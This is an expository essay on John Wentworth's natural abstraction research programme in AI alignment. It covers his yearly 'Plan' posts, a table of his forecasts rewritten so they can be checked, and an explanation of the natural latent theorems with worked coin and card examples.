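# Natural abstraction research: forecasts of progress compared with results

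## What natural abstraction research is trying to do

Natural abstraction research is a small branch of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its central claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that a wide variety of minds, including people and neural networks, come to use much the same concepts when they evolve or are trained in the same environment. If the hypothesis holds, an AI that learned about the world on its own would develop something close to the human concept of a tree, and researchers could hope to find that concept inside it.

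John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began a project to test the hypothesis in 2021 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. By 2023 he was working on it day to day with David Lorell. Near the end of each year Wentworth publishes an account of how the research is supposed to help with alignment. There are five so far, and together they make up The Plan:

- *The Plan*, December 2021, the original, written as questions and answers
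- *The Plan – 2022 Update*, 1 December 2022
- *The Plan – 2023 Version*, 29 December 2023, a full restatement from the beginning
- *The Plan – 2024 Update*, 31 December 2024
- *The Plan – 2025 Update*, 31 December 2025

The last two are updates to the 2023 Version, which is the one to read for the full argument.

Very few people work on natural abstractions. In the 2024 Update, Wentworth credited the results up to then to "just myself and one other person". The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates one to ten full-time workers and lists Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but nothing suggests that many more people are involved.

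### Trees and gases

Someone looking at a tree from across a field can learn almost nothing about where any one of its molecules is, because the motion of the air in between obscures that information. They can still learn the tree's overall shape and what it has in common with other trees. In *Alignment By Default*, the post that named the hypothesis, Wentworth argued that the concept "tree" is a summary of the information that reaches a distant observer. A mind with limited memory benefits from keeping that summary and dropping the rest, whatever the mind is made of.

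His evidence came from neural networks. In several kinds of network that learn only to predict their data, researchers could find a simple internal signal for trees: one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the combined activity of a few neurons. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest has no such signal, even though it contains every tree. The network results are suggestive, but some of the agreement may arise because the networks learn from photographs that people took, at human scale, of things people notice.

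A second argument starts from how fast children learn words. A one-megabyte image contains about 8 million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting them into "dog" and "not dog". Picking out an arbitrary rule would take around 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that people need only one to five. They must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and the speaker's list must match the listener's even though the two have seen different dogs. The argument is strong for humans but weaker for AI, because human children share a brain design as well as a world.

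The temperature of a gas is the clearest example, because it follows almost entirely from the physics. When molecules bounce around in a sealed box, each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. The uncertainty grows exponentially, so the starting details are soon useless for prediction. Only the quantities that collisions cannot change remain useful, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. If the number of molecules and the size of the box are fixed, energy and temperature carry the same information, so temperature is close to all that anyone can use to predict the gas. In the 2025 Update, Wentworth stressed that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person. Near equilibrium, an observer can also measure the temperature from any reasonably large patch of the gas. Much of the later mathematics concerns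 "natural latents", the term *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses for hidden quantities with roughly these properties.

How far does the gas example stretch? When he announced the project in April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
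- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He thought the first two should be tested by experiment and the last settled mainly by theorems, with experiments to show which theorems were worth proving. The gas example supports abstractability very well, but it supports the other two claims only for gases. Someone could accept everything above about temperature and still doubt that "tree" works the same way, let alone "fairness".

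That doubt matters most for human values. A commenter on the 2025 Update argued that concepts like love and humour depend on how a particular mind is built, so they might never be natural for an AI with a different design. Wentworth had already given a partial answer in *Alignment By Default*. He conceded that values are not objects in the way trees are, but suggested that they are part of the information contained in the concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. An AI's concept of humans would then include human values, though he was less sure that they would be represented in a form anyone could identify.

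### From shared concepts to a safe AI

People's goals concern things like trees, cars and other people, not individual quantum fields. An AI that serves those goals therefore needs some way to represent these things, and its builders need to know which of its internal structures represents what. Researchers try to find this out through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

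In the 2023 Version, Wentworth complains that interpretability researchers tend to pick units that are easy to measure, such as single neurons, and assume that concepts correspond to those units. The units turn out to respond to several unrelated things at once. He sees this as a sign that researchers chose the wrong unit, and he thinks a theory of abstraction should tell them what to look for instead.

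Suppose someone had such a theory and could read an AI's concepts reliably. The next move is "retargeting the search", which Wentworth set out in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It needs two assumptions. Some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis must hold, so that the AI has an internal concept worth aiming at (human values, say, or what the user intends). And training must have produced a general-purpose search process inside the AI, meaning machinery that takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. Then the procedure is short:

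1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

The method is attractive because engineers write the goal into the AI directly, rather than training the AI with rewards and hoping it learns the right goal. They still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth himself thought the method on its own was too fragile to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

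The second assumption drew sharper criticism. Under the same post, commenters argued that search is slow and that training rewards shortcuts specialised to the task. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it also relies on a lot of stored knowledge about which positions win. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be worthless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide between any two points. He also pointed to people, such as a colleague whose job over a couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies and shipping books abroad. That looks a lot like one search process that keeps getting new targets.

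Natural abstraction research works on the first assumption and mostly doesn't address the second. A complete theory of concepts would therefore not be enough if AIs turned out to have no search to retarget. Wentworth held in the 2023 Version that such a theory would still remove the main obstacle to powerful interpretability, which would be worth having anyway.

### The steps of The Plan

Retargeting the search was not part of The Plan at the start. The steps changed between 2021 and 2023 as follows.

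| | As of 2021 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sort out the fundamental confusions about agency | Sort out the fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction, far enough for interpretability that works and generalises robustly |
| Next | Ambitious value learning: build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them | Look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, then retarget the search |
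| After that | "…", then "profit" | The same |

The last row is a joke about business plans, but it is a fair warning about the level of detail.

"Agency" loosely means having a picture of the world and using it to pursue a goal. Even basic questions about agency are confusing, such as whether a bacterium is an agent, or whether a trained network contains smaller agents and what those agents want. In 2021 Wentworth planned to start with abstraction, because so many of these questions involved it, and then move on to what he named selection theorems, which are results about which internal structures evolution or training tends to produce, and why. For example, such a theorem might explain why organisms and trained networks are both so modular.

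The 2022 Update explains most of the change in the second step. Wentworth had come to think corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be a workable target for early superhuman systems. Human values remained his long-term aim, but for the medium term he now wanted to find out by experiment which targets an AI's own concepts could naturally express. He wrote that his daily work stayed the same because both targets required understanding abstraction.

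The 2023 version of The Plan presents its steps as a median happy trajectory, one route among many, and Wentworth says he is not really trying to make that particular route happen. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block progress along many routes at once. He compares this to the position of someone in 1940 who wants a solid-state amplifier. That person can't know which design will win, but good tools for measuring fields and charges inside materials will help with nearly all of them. This is a sensible way to choose research under uncertainty. It also means that the listed steps may change while the underlying research stays the same, so anyone checking The Plan has to look at the two separately.

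### A thermometer for abstractions

From the beginning, Wentworth has wanted a thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that takes an environment and returns the natural abstractions in it in a standard format. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls this the project's holy grail. It would be the most direct test of the hypothesis, since anyone could run it on the real world and check whether the results included trees and cars. It would also make vague questions measurable, such as whether a neural network has a concept of trees or of human values. *The Plan* compares its arrival to the arrival of the ordinary thermometer in the study of heat.

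A theorem isn't enough, because someone could prove exactly what an abstraction is and still be unable to find one in a network with billions of parameters. The obvious way to compute what information survives at a distance is to average over every possible value of all the noisy variables in between, but that calculation is infeasible for any realistic system. In 2021, Wentworth therefore listed finding algorithms that get the answer without it as the first practical job. The next was to find an efficient way to check whether a network has learned a given abstraction.

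He calls this kind of work the theory-practice gap, meaning everything between having a theorem and having a method that does something useful on a real system. He considers crossing the gap part of the understanding, because a theorist whose theory fails in practice is still confused. He also thinks the gap is hardest to cross the first few times. For example, once the first field-effect transistor worked, engineers could build many other solid-state devices without much new theory.

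When Wentworth and Lorell think an idea might work, they code a toy case as a step between theory and a usable tool. Examples include the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) and a simplified model of a magnet. The 2023 Version says the coding takes days, while working out what to try next takes much longer. A toy case can expose a mistake quickly, but it is still far from a working measuring instrument. In the 2024 Update, Wentworth's standard for closing that gap was a product whose users could tell him how well the theory works. A claim of progress in this research might refer to a theorem, a toy case or a usable tool, and these are easy to confuse.

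### What a plan like this can forecast

The Plan contains forecasts as well as steps, and they concern three quite different things.

Some forecasts are about the researchers' own results, such as when an algorithm for extracting abstractions will be ready to demonstrate. Wentworth and Lorell have the most control over these results and know the most about them. These forecasts are also the easiest for an outsider to check, provided they describe the algorithm specifically enough that everyone would recognise it.

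Other forecasts are about the wider field of alignment, such as Wentworth's predictions about whether it will acquire a paradigm. A paradigm is a shared set of questions, tools and standards that lets researchers build on one another's results. Whether the field acquires one depends on what many other people decide to work on. These predictions are also harder to score, because people can disagree about whether a paradigm has arrived even when they agree about who published what.

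The remaining forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two theorists have almost no influence on the arrival date, but it is their deadline, because *The Plan* is a plan to solve the problem before AGI "kills us all".

The main question, whether The Plan will work in time, combines all of these. The project could prove every theorem on schedule and still fail if AGI came first. It could also fall far behind its milestones and still succeed if AI progressed slowly for a decade or other researchers took up the problem. A single probability of success is therefore a poor guide to how well Wentworth predicts his own work, and the forecasts need separate scores.

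## Listing the forecasts so that they can be checked

Wentworth makes most of his forecasts in passing. Some are in brackets, some answer an imagined objection, and several have no date. Scoring them requires turning each one into a statement that will be clearly true or false at a known time.

Forecasts from AI companies need the same treatment. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast has a date and a description, but people could still argue about whether a given system fits that description. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the prediction and also works out what someone would have to observe for it to be true.

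### What to record

A checker needs six things for each forecast:

- the date when Wentworth published it
- his exact words
- the deadline, as a calendar date
- how confident he was
- any conditions
- what would count as success

The deadline is counted from the publication date. In *The Plan*, published on 10 December 2021, Wentworth expected alignment research to acquire a paradigm "in the next ~5 years", so the deadline is about December 2026. Because the "~" allows some slack, it would be unfair to count a paradigm that arrived in mid-2027 as a miss, but one that arrived in 2031 would clearly be late.

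It is safest to score a forecast's original wording, because forecasts can change when people repeat them, even when forecasters repeat their own. *The Plan* contains two separate forecasts, a better than 50% chance of success before AGI arrives and a median of 10 to 15 years until AGI. In January 2023, The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) advertised Wentworth's view as alignment in 10 to 15 years with greater than 50/50 probability. If AGI took until 2050 and a working alignment method was ready in 2045, the original forecast of success before AGI would be right and the podcast's version wrong. Wentworth had made a similar change himself in December 2022, when he wrote that The Plan was optimistic about solving alignment in the next 10 to 15 years.

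Wentworth's 10 to 15 years was a range for his median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. He was unsure of that date and put it between late 2031 and late 2036. He wasn't predicting that AGI would arrive within that range, so an arrival in 2029 or 2045 wouldn't by itself prove him wrong. He also called the figure a gut estimate, based on how much AI had surprised him over the previous decade.

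Some forecasts apply only under certain conditions. At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two AGI scenarios, which depended on whether models like o1 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, could reach "criticality". A model reaches criticality when it can improve itself without human help and in more than a narrow area. If such models could do this, he expected criticality in 2 to 3 years. If they couldn't, he considered about 10 years reasonable and an AI winter (a slump in funding and interest) likely in the next year or so. His "median guess" was that they couldn't, which for a yes-or-no question means a probability above 50%, although he wasn't very confident. A checker has to find out which condition held and ignore the forecasts that depended on the other one.

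A second conditional forecast applies only if Wentworth decides that time is running out. In 2021 he said he would not change strategy much until AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, because he allowed that long to put together an alignment method from whatever he understood by then. He expected this to take less than 12 months and added the rest as a safety margin. He repeated the figures in the 2023 Version of *The Plan*.

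What counts as success is usually the hardest part of a forecast to pin down. A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth publishes, liked the April 2021 post announcing the project but couldn't tell from it what would count as success or failure in testing the hypothesis. The product Wentworth hoped for in 2023 was also poorly defined. He and Lorell were experimenting with a network that generates images, and wrote that if it went well they would "probably turn it into a simple product", but they didn't say what the product would do.

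*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a conversation about one of his grant applications, helps a little by giving a standard for a planned product. Wentworth said that almost nobody had usefully built on his technical writing, so he wanted feedback from users instead, through something between a research group's web demonstration and a business. He said that if he and Lorell were doing their jobs well, even a rough product should do things that nobody else could do at the time. A sceptic can test this by trying to name an existing tool that does the same job.

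### Hopes, plans and predictions

A prediction is a statement that something will happen, or will happen with some probability. The five-year paradigm forecast is a prediction because Wentworth said he expected the paradigm to arrive. He also called this forecast a crucial part of his model, so if the paradigm doesn't arrive, he was wrong about something important.

A hope commits Wentworth to much less than a forecast does. The 2023 Version describes two lines of research, one on which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and the other on which structures inside a trained or evolved system are the natural units for representing things. His "big hope" was a grand theorem joining the two, which would show that certain structures inside such systems tend to match the natural abstractions around them. Ideally, the theorem would also show which parts of a brain and a neural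 network represent the same thing in the world. People can reasonably hope for a result they think has a 20% chance, so if the theorem never appears, that is bad news for the project but weak evidence that Wentworth forecasts badly.

Plans are harder to classify. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (October 2022), Wentworth contrasted his work with that of a student who wants to become a doctor. The student knows the steps and tries to make each one happen. Because nobody knows the steps to solving alignment, Wentworth treats his plan as a prediction of the most likely path, given his efforts.

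The most likely path can still be unlikely. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of going as described if the earlier ones did. The chance that all five do is 0.7^5, or about 17%, but every other detailed path might be even less likely. The better than 50% chance in *The Plan* therefore doesn't apply to its particular steps. When Wentworth sketched two routes to a paradigm, he added that his optimism also rested on many variations and on entirely different routes. The "median happy trajectory" of 2023 also assumes a good ending.

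The six-month project of 2021 is a plan of a simpler kind, a commitment to spend time on something. On 6 April, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth said he would work on the project for at least the next six months. He proposed three types of experiment:

- Simulate something realistic in low-level detail, and see whether a short summary captures all the information that matters far away.
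- Run the same kind of simulation, and see whether the summaries are concepts that people recognise.
- Train an AI in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, and look for those abstractions inside it.

The fair target for this forecast is developing the tools, rather than finishing all three by October. Wentworth put practical algorithms first in the April post. In the September follow-up, he described his main goal for the six months as developing tools to make the experiments feasible, including theorems, algorithms and working code. That description deserves some suspicion because he wrote it near the end of the period, when he already knew how the work had gone, but it agrees with what he wrote in April.

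### From a quotation to a row

The forecast in *The Plan* that is easiest to check is in parentheses, just after Wentworth explains what he would do if AGI were two years away. He wrote that he would "actually expect/hope" to "have efficient algorithms demo-ready in the first half of next year". Some engineers would then apply the algorithms to interpretability while he worked on other things.

He published on 10 December 2021, so the deadline is 30 June 2022. The part about engineers needs its own row because it has no date and depends on other people.

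"Expect/hope" leaves Wentworth's confidence unclear, because only "expect" implies that he thought the result more likely than not. In December 2022 he referred back to the algorithms as something he "was hoping to have", which sounds weaker. But by then the deadline had passed and he knew the result, so we can't tell from that remark how confident he had been. The row therefore uses his original wording.

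The sentence before the brackets is about extracting abstractions, so these algorithms are meant to do that, as a first step towards the thermometer. In April 2021 Wentworth had said that the algorithms didn't have to be perfectly general or precise, but had to work on a reasonable variety of realistic systems. In September he felt "very close" to a program that would extract abstractions from a low-level simulation.

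"Efficient" has a fairly clear meaning here too. One way to represent an abstraction is to write out how the state of some patches of wood in a chair depends on the state of distant patches. Wentworth pointed out that the size of this record is roughly the number of states per patch raised to the power of the number of patches. With 10 states and 100 patches, that is 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An efficient algorithm must at least avoid this exponential growth.

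"Demo-ready" should mean that someone else can watch the program run and inspect its output. A program for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, wouldn't count, because Wentworth already had a working example when the six months began.

The forecast succeeded if, by 30 June 2022, Wentworth could show other people efficient code that finds the abstractions in several realistic simulations. A more generous checker might accept a single non-linear system. Either standard is defensible, but the checker has to choose one before looking at the results, because it is tempting to pick the one that gives the expected answer.

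### Awkward cases

In December 2022 Wentworth revealed an estimate he had kept private for a year, that The Plan would take about 8 years. He expected to need 3 years for the core concepts and 5 for crossing the theory-practice gap. This was his inside view, based on the details of his own project. He explained that the better than 50% chance had been an outside view, based on how projects usually go. It allowed for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take.

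Wentworth first published the 8-year figure in December 2022, along with his sense that the year's progress had matched or slightly beaten it. Nobody else could have checked the figure before then, and people often misremember their private estimates, so the first year shouldn't count for or against him. Since then it has been a public forecast, with 7 years left at publication and due around the end of 2029.

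The 3 years for core concepts don't quite set a separate deadline at the end of 2024, because Wentworth expected to mix the two kinds of work, with more of the theory near the beginning. The 3 years' worth of theory could therefore take more than 3 calendar years. If the concepts were still missing at the end of 2024, that would be a warning sign, but the forecast wouldn't definitely have failed.

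Wentworth attached a fallback to the paradigm forecast. If the whole field didn't acquire a paradigm in about 5 years, he expected at the very least to have a workable one himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it. The two forecasts need separate rows. Otherwise, if the field had no paradigm, the forecast could still be counted as a success because Wentworth had his own, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

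In 2022 Wentworth also gave a 40% chance that within 1 to 2 years the field would converge on "primarily" working to decode the internal language of neural networks. If this didn't happen, that alone wouldn't make the forecast wrong. A checker would need a number of similar forecasts to tell whether his 40% guesses come true about 40% of the time. "Primarily" also needs a threshold, and more than half of alignment researchers is a natural one.

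The 2021 and 2024 success estimates are for different outcomes. The 2021 estimate was the chance that The Plan would work in time, while the 2024 estimate was the chance of "a good outcome", which Wentworth put "definitely below 50%" without a firm number. A good outcome could also come about in other ways, for example if someone else solved alignment. But if The Plan's success would itself be a good outcome, its chance of success can't exceed the chance of a good outcome, so his confidence in The Plan must also have fallen below 50%. We can't tell how far it fell, because his words fit both a drop from 51% to 49% and a drop from 90% to 5%.

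Also in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to be 3 to 4 times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought that working with Lorell had already made him about 3 times as productive, and that another gain of that size was "very plausible", especially if they could get regular feedback from experiments. This forecast is hard to check because it has no deadline and nobody has a good way to measure a theorist's productivity. The estimate of what they needed is more useful as a statement about pace. Taken literally, it means that at their current speed they would finish only a quarter to a third of the necessary work in the time they had.

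Some rows overlap. The April project, the "very close" forecast from September and the demo-ready algorithms forecast in December all concern roughly the same program. If that program never appeared, a simple count of hits and misses would include the same failure three times.

### The list

Where Wentworth gave no success condition, the last column has a reasonable reading of his words.

| Published | Forecast | Strength | Due | What would count as success |
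|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2021 | At least six months' work towards the three types of experiment | Plan | Early October 2021 | Tools that make the experiments feasible on realistic simulations |
| 20 September 2021 | "Very close" to a program that extracts abstractions from a simulation | Prediction, no number | No date | The program works on more than linear systems |
| 10 December 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | "Expect/hope" | 30 June 2022 | Other people can watch the code find abstractions in several realistic simulations |
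| 10 December 2021 | Engineers apply those algorithms to interpretability | "Expect/hope" | No date | Someone else uses them to study a trained network |
| 10 December 2021 | After abstraction, the next major topic is why evolved and trained systems are modular | Plan | No date | A theory that says when modularity appears and why |
| 10 December 2021 | The Plan works in time | Better than 50% | Before dangerous AGI | A working alignment method exists when AGI builders need it |
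| 10 December 2021 | AGI arrives | Median of 10–15 years, a gut estimate | Median between December 2031 and December 2036 | AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people |
| 10 December 2021 | Alignment research acquires a paradigm | Prediction, no number | About December 2026 | Researchers share a general roadmap and set of tools |
| 10 December 2021 | Wentworth at least has a workable paradigm himself | Prediction, no number | About December 2026 | His questions and tools reliably produce results that build on one another |
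| 10 December 2021, repeated in 2023 | If AGI is close, he can put together an alignment method from what he knows | 18–24 months with a safety margin, under 12 expected | Counted from when he switches strategy | A usable method within that time |
| 1 December 2022, private since 2021 | The Plan takes about 8 years, 3 for core concepts and 5 for practice | Inside view, no number | About the end of 2029 | The core concepts are settled and work on real systems |
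| 1 December 2022 | The field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks | 40% | December 2023 to December 2024 | More than half of alignment researchers mainly work on it |
| December 2022, in a comment | AGI arrives in about 5 years | 20–30% | About the end of 2027 | As for AGI above |
| 29 December 2023 | A grand theorem links structures inside minds to natural abstractions outside them | "Big hope" | "Medium term", no date | A proof that covers a broad class of trained or evolved systems |
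| 29 December 2023 | If the image-network experiments succeed, they become a simple product | "Probably" | No date | Users can do something that no existing tool allows |
| 31 December 2024 | A good outcome | Below 50%, no firm number | No date | Humanity gets through the arrival of AGI safely |
| 31 December 2024 | The researchers need to be 3–4 times as productive, and could be | Gain "very plausible" | No date | A clear and lasting rise in useful results |
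| 31 December 2024 | Models like o1 and o3 don't reach criticality, even with the next generation of base model | "Median guess", low confidence | No date | No such model can improve itself broadly without human help |
| 31 December 2024 | If they don't, AGI capable of criticality is about 10 years away | "Seem reasonable" | About the end of 2034 | AI can improve itself broadly without human help |
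| 31 December 2024 | If they don't, there is another AI winter | "Likely" | About the end of 2025 | A marked fall in AI funding and interest |
| 31 December 2024 | If they do, criticality comes in 2–3 years | "Probably" | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | AI can improve itself broadly without human help |
| 31 December 2025 | The researchers look for the next "foothold" on natural abstraction | Plan | No date | A rigorous result on one of the problems they list |

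Wentworth gave the five-year AGI estimate in a longer comment that explained his reasoning. He thought human-level AI needed about one more advance in deep learning as big as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He said that if a couple of years went by without one, he would expect AGI considerably later. His median date for AGI already fell in that slower scenario.

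The 2025 Update of *The Plan* contributes only the last row. Wentworth describes the search for a foothold as wide open and very exploratory, and gives no dates or probabilities for the next steps. A commenter asked how his AGI estimate had changed, and suggested a middle case in which progress continues but criticality is still about 5 years away. Wentworth does list the problems that a foothold should address, including why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, take the same form, and how to work out high-level laws, such as the gas laws, efficiently from low-level details. A reader could use that list to recognise a success.

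## Checking the forecasts about theory

*The Plan* forecast that the core concepts of abstraction would take about 3 years from December 2021. To check this, an outsider has to know what Wentworth and Lorell have proved and whether the proofs are right. Other researchers have made this much easier by going through most of the proofs. In one case they found a mistake that invalidated a result the pair had spent months on.

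### Information at a distance

Wentworth proved the Telephone Theorem in 2021, a few months before *The Plan*. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player passes on the wrong answer 10% of the time. The first listener's answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original, where 1 bit would settle the question. By the twentieth listener, about 0.0001 bits are left. If nobody makes mistakes, the full bit gets through however long the line is. More generally, according to the theorem, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost over a long enough distance.

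In a physical system, an object can be surrounded by nested layers, so that any influence from the object has to cross each layer to reach the next. An outer layer can't hold more information about the object than the layers inside it, and the amount can't go below zero, so it eventually levels off. Wentworth explained in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that beyond that point, information can survive only through exact constraints, meaning quantities that are equal in both layers, like the energy of an isolated gas at two different times. He had found this condition two and a half months earlier but dropped it because he thought it applied only to systems without randomness.

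In *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally proved the theorem, but they thought it showed less than Wentworth had claimed. He had called abstractability "basically proven". Abstractability requires a summary much smaller than the system, but the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size, so even a system that perfectly copies every detail satisfies it. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite distance, so it leaves out most everyday abstractions. For example, someone standing next to a gear can see how fast it turns, but that information is gone in another galaxy.

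Wentworth's other theorem of 2021 concerns the form a distribution takes when a small summary exists. For coin flips, the number of heads is a complete summary, because the order of the flips adds nothing about the coin's bias. The classical Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem covers independent data like this. If a summary of fixed size is enough however much data arrives, then under mild conditions the data follow an exponential-family distribution. This means that the unknown quantity θ affects the relative probabilities of different data only through the factor

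exp(u(θ) · [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)])

For the coin, θ is the probability of heads, the sum counts the heads, and u(θ) = ln(θ / (1 − θ)).

Wentworth's generalised version lets the variables influence one another, provided each depends directly on only a few others, but a limited number of variables may then be exceptions to the pattern. Chan and colleagues also proved this version formally, apart from some technical conditions. An exponential-family distribution needs far less memory than a full table of probabilities, so the theorem was a promising step towards an algorithm. However, it assumes that a small summary exists, and in September 2021 Wentworth still wasn't sure how to apply it to abstractions.

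In 2022 Wentworth tried to join the two theorems. He conjectured that distant parts of the world, given the information they share, always follow an exponential-family (or maximum-entropy) distribution, and that the conserved quantities from the Telephone Theorem supply the functions in the exponent. Physicists already describe gases this way. The proof required that a system with few direct connections still have few after an observer learns the shared information. Wentworth was hopeful about the proof in December 2022, but by March 2023 he had told Chan and colleagues that it was wrong. He also thought there was an 80% chance that the conjecture itself was false.

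The foundations kept changing after that. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, an index of posts on the subject, lists an approach based on "minimal latents" from December 2022, a "Lightcone Theorem" offered as a better foundation in May 2023, and natural latents, the version that lasted, from December 2023.

### What a natural latent is

Take a system with observable parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable Λ. In the September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

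- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent of one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: anyone who sees a single part can work out Λ, so H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every j.

H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits that someone who has seen Xⱼ would still need to determine Λ. An older and weaker form of redundancy requires only that an observer who misses any one part can still work out Λ from the rest. With two parts, the two forms are the same because leaving one part out leaves only the other.

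For example, suppose a dealer secretly picks red or black, and two players each draw a card at random from separate packs of that colour. The colour is a natural latent because each player can tell it from their own card, and once it is known, one player's card gives no further information about the other's. When a natural latent is exact, the parts always share some quantity and are independent given that quantity.

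Many systems have no natural latent, and exact ones are rare. The card example has an exact one only because a red card and a black card can never appear together. Wentworth and Lorell stressed this dependence on zero probabilities when they introduced natural latents. If the dealer occasionally mixes up the packs, a player can no longer be certain of the colour, and the latent is only approximately natural.

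Both conditions therefore have an error, measured in bits. For two parts, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information X₁ still carries about X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). These errors are an advance on the Telephone Theorem because they apply to finite systems at finite distances.

### Translating between two minds

The paper's main result concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

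The "if" half follows from a more general theorem. Let Λ be any latent with mediation error ε_med, and Λ′ any latent with redundancy error ε_red. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

With zero errors, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ exactly. The original proof manipulates diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post by an outside reader, proves the theorem again with information theory. In that language, the two-part case is short. The uncertainty about Λ′ splits into what remains after seeing X₁ and what X₁ resolves:

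H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ)

1. The uncertainty that remains is at most ε_red, because Λ′ is redundant and X₁ nearly determines it.
2. The amount X₁ resolves is at most I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂). Mediation limits the first term here to ε_med. The other is at most ε_red, since X₂ also nearly determines Λ′ and leaves little for X₁ to add.

Adding these up gives the bound. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ′, and everything they have in common has to go through Λ.

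The theorem applies with Λ as Bob's latent and Λ′ as Alice's. To prove the "only if" half, we use the fact that X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate, so Bob can choose either as his latent. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so it must be redundant, meaning that she can determine it from either part alone.

If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept up to relabelling. This result is the closest so far to a proof of the natural abstraction hypothesis. But it assumes Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and it doesn't show that real minds learn natural latents when they exist.

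The predictions also have to agree much more closely than one might expect. Suppose Alice is almost certain that two files of a million bits each are identical, and Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the entire file, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the files share no information. Their latents differ by a million bits, although about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view.

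### 1,000 flips of a coin

A coin of unknown bias shows how loosely the word "approximately" is used. Suppose someone flips it 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping dice rolls this way because a single roll reveals very little about the bias, while 500 reveal a lot.

Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent given the bias, but redundancy does not hold exactly. If the probability of heads is 0.6, the estimate from each half has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.02. One half might give 0.61 and the other 0.58.

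If every bias is equally likely at the start, an observer learns about 3.9 bits about the bias from one half of the flips and about 4.4 bits from both halves. The second half adds only about 0.5 bits, so most of the information is redundant. This gain doesn't disappear with more flips, because doubling the data always adds about the same amount.

Under the strict definition, the redundancy error is infinite, because the exact bias has endless decimal places and no finite number of flips can determine it. One of two ways around this is to relax redundancy and require only that an observer who has seen half the flips learns little more about Λ from the other half. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this looser condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the strict condition a deterministic natural latent.

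The alternative is a cruder latent, such as whether heads or tails is more common. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that, for two batches of 1,000 flips, an observer who has seen one batch is still uncertain about the majority in the other by 0.058 bits on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. For two halves of 500 flips, the same calculation gives about 0.08 and 0.16 bits.

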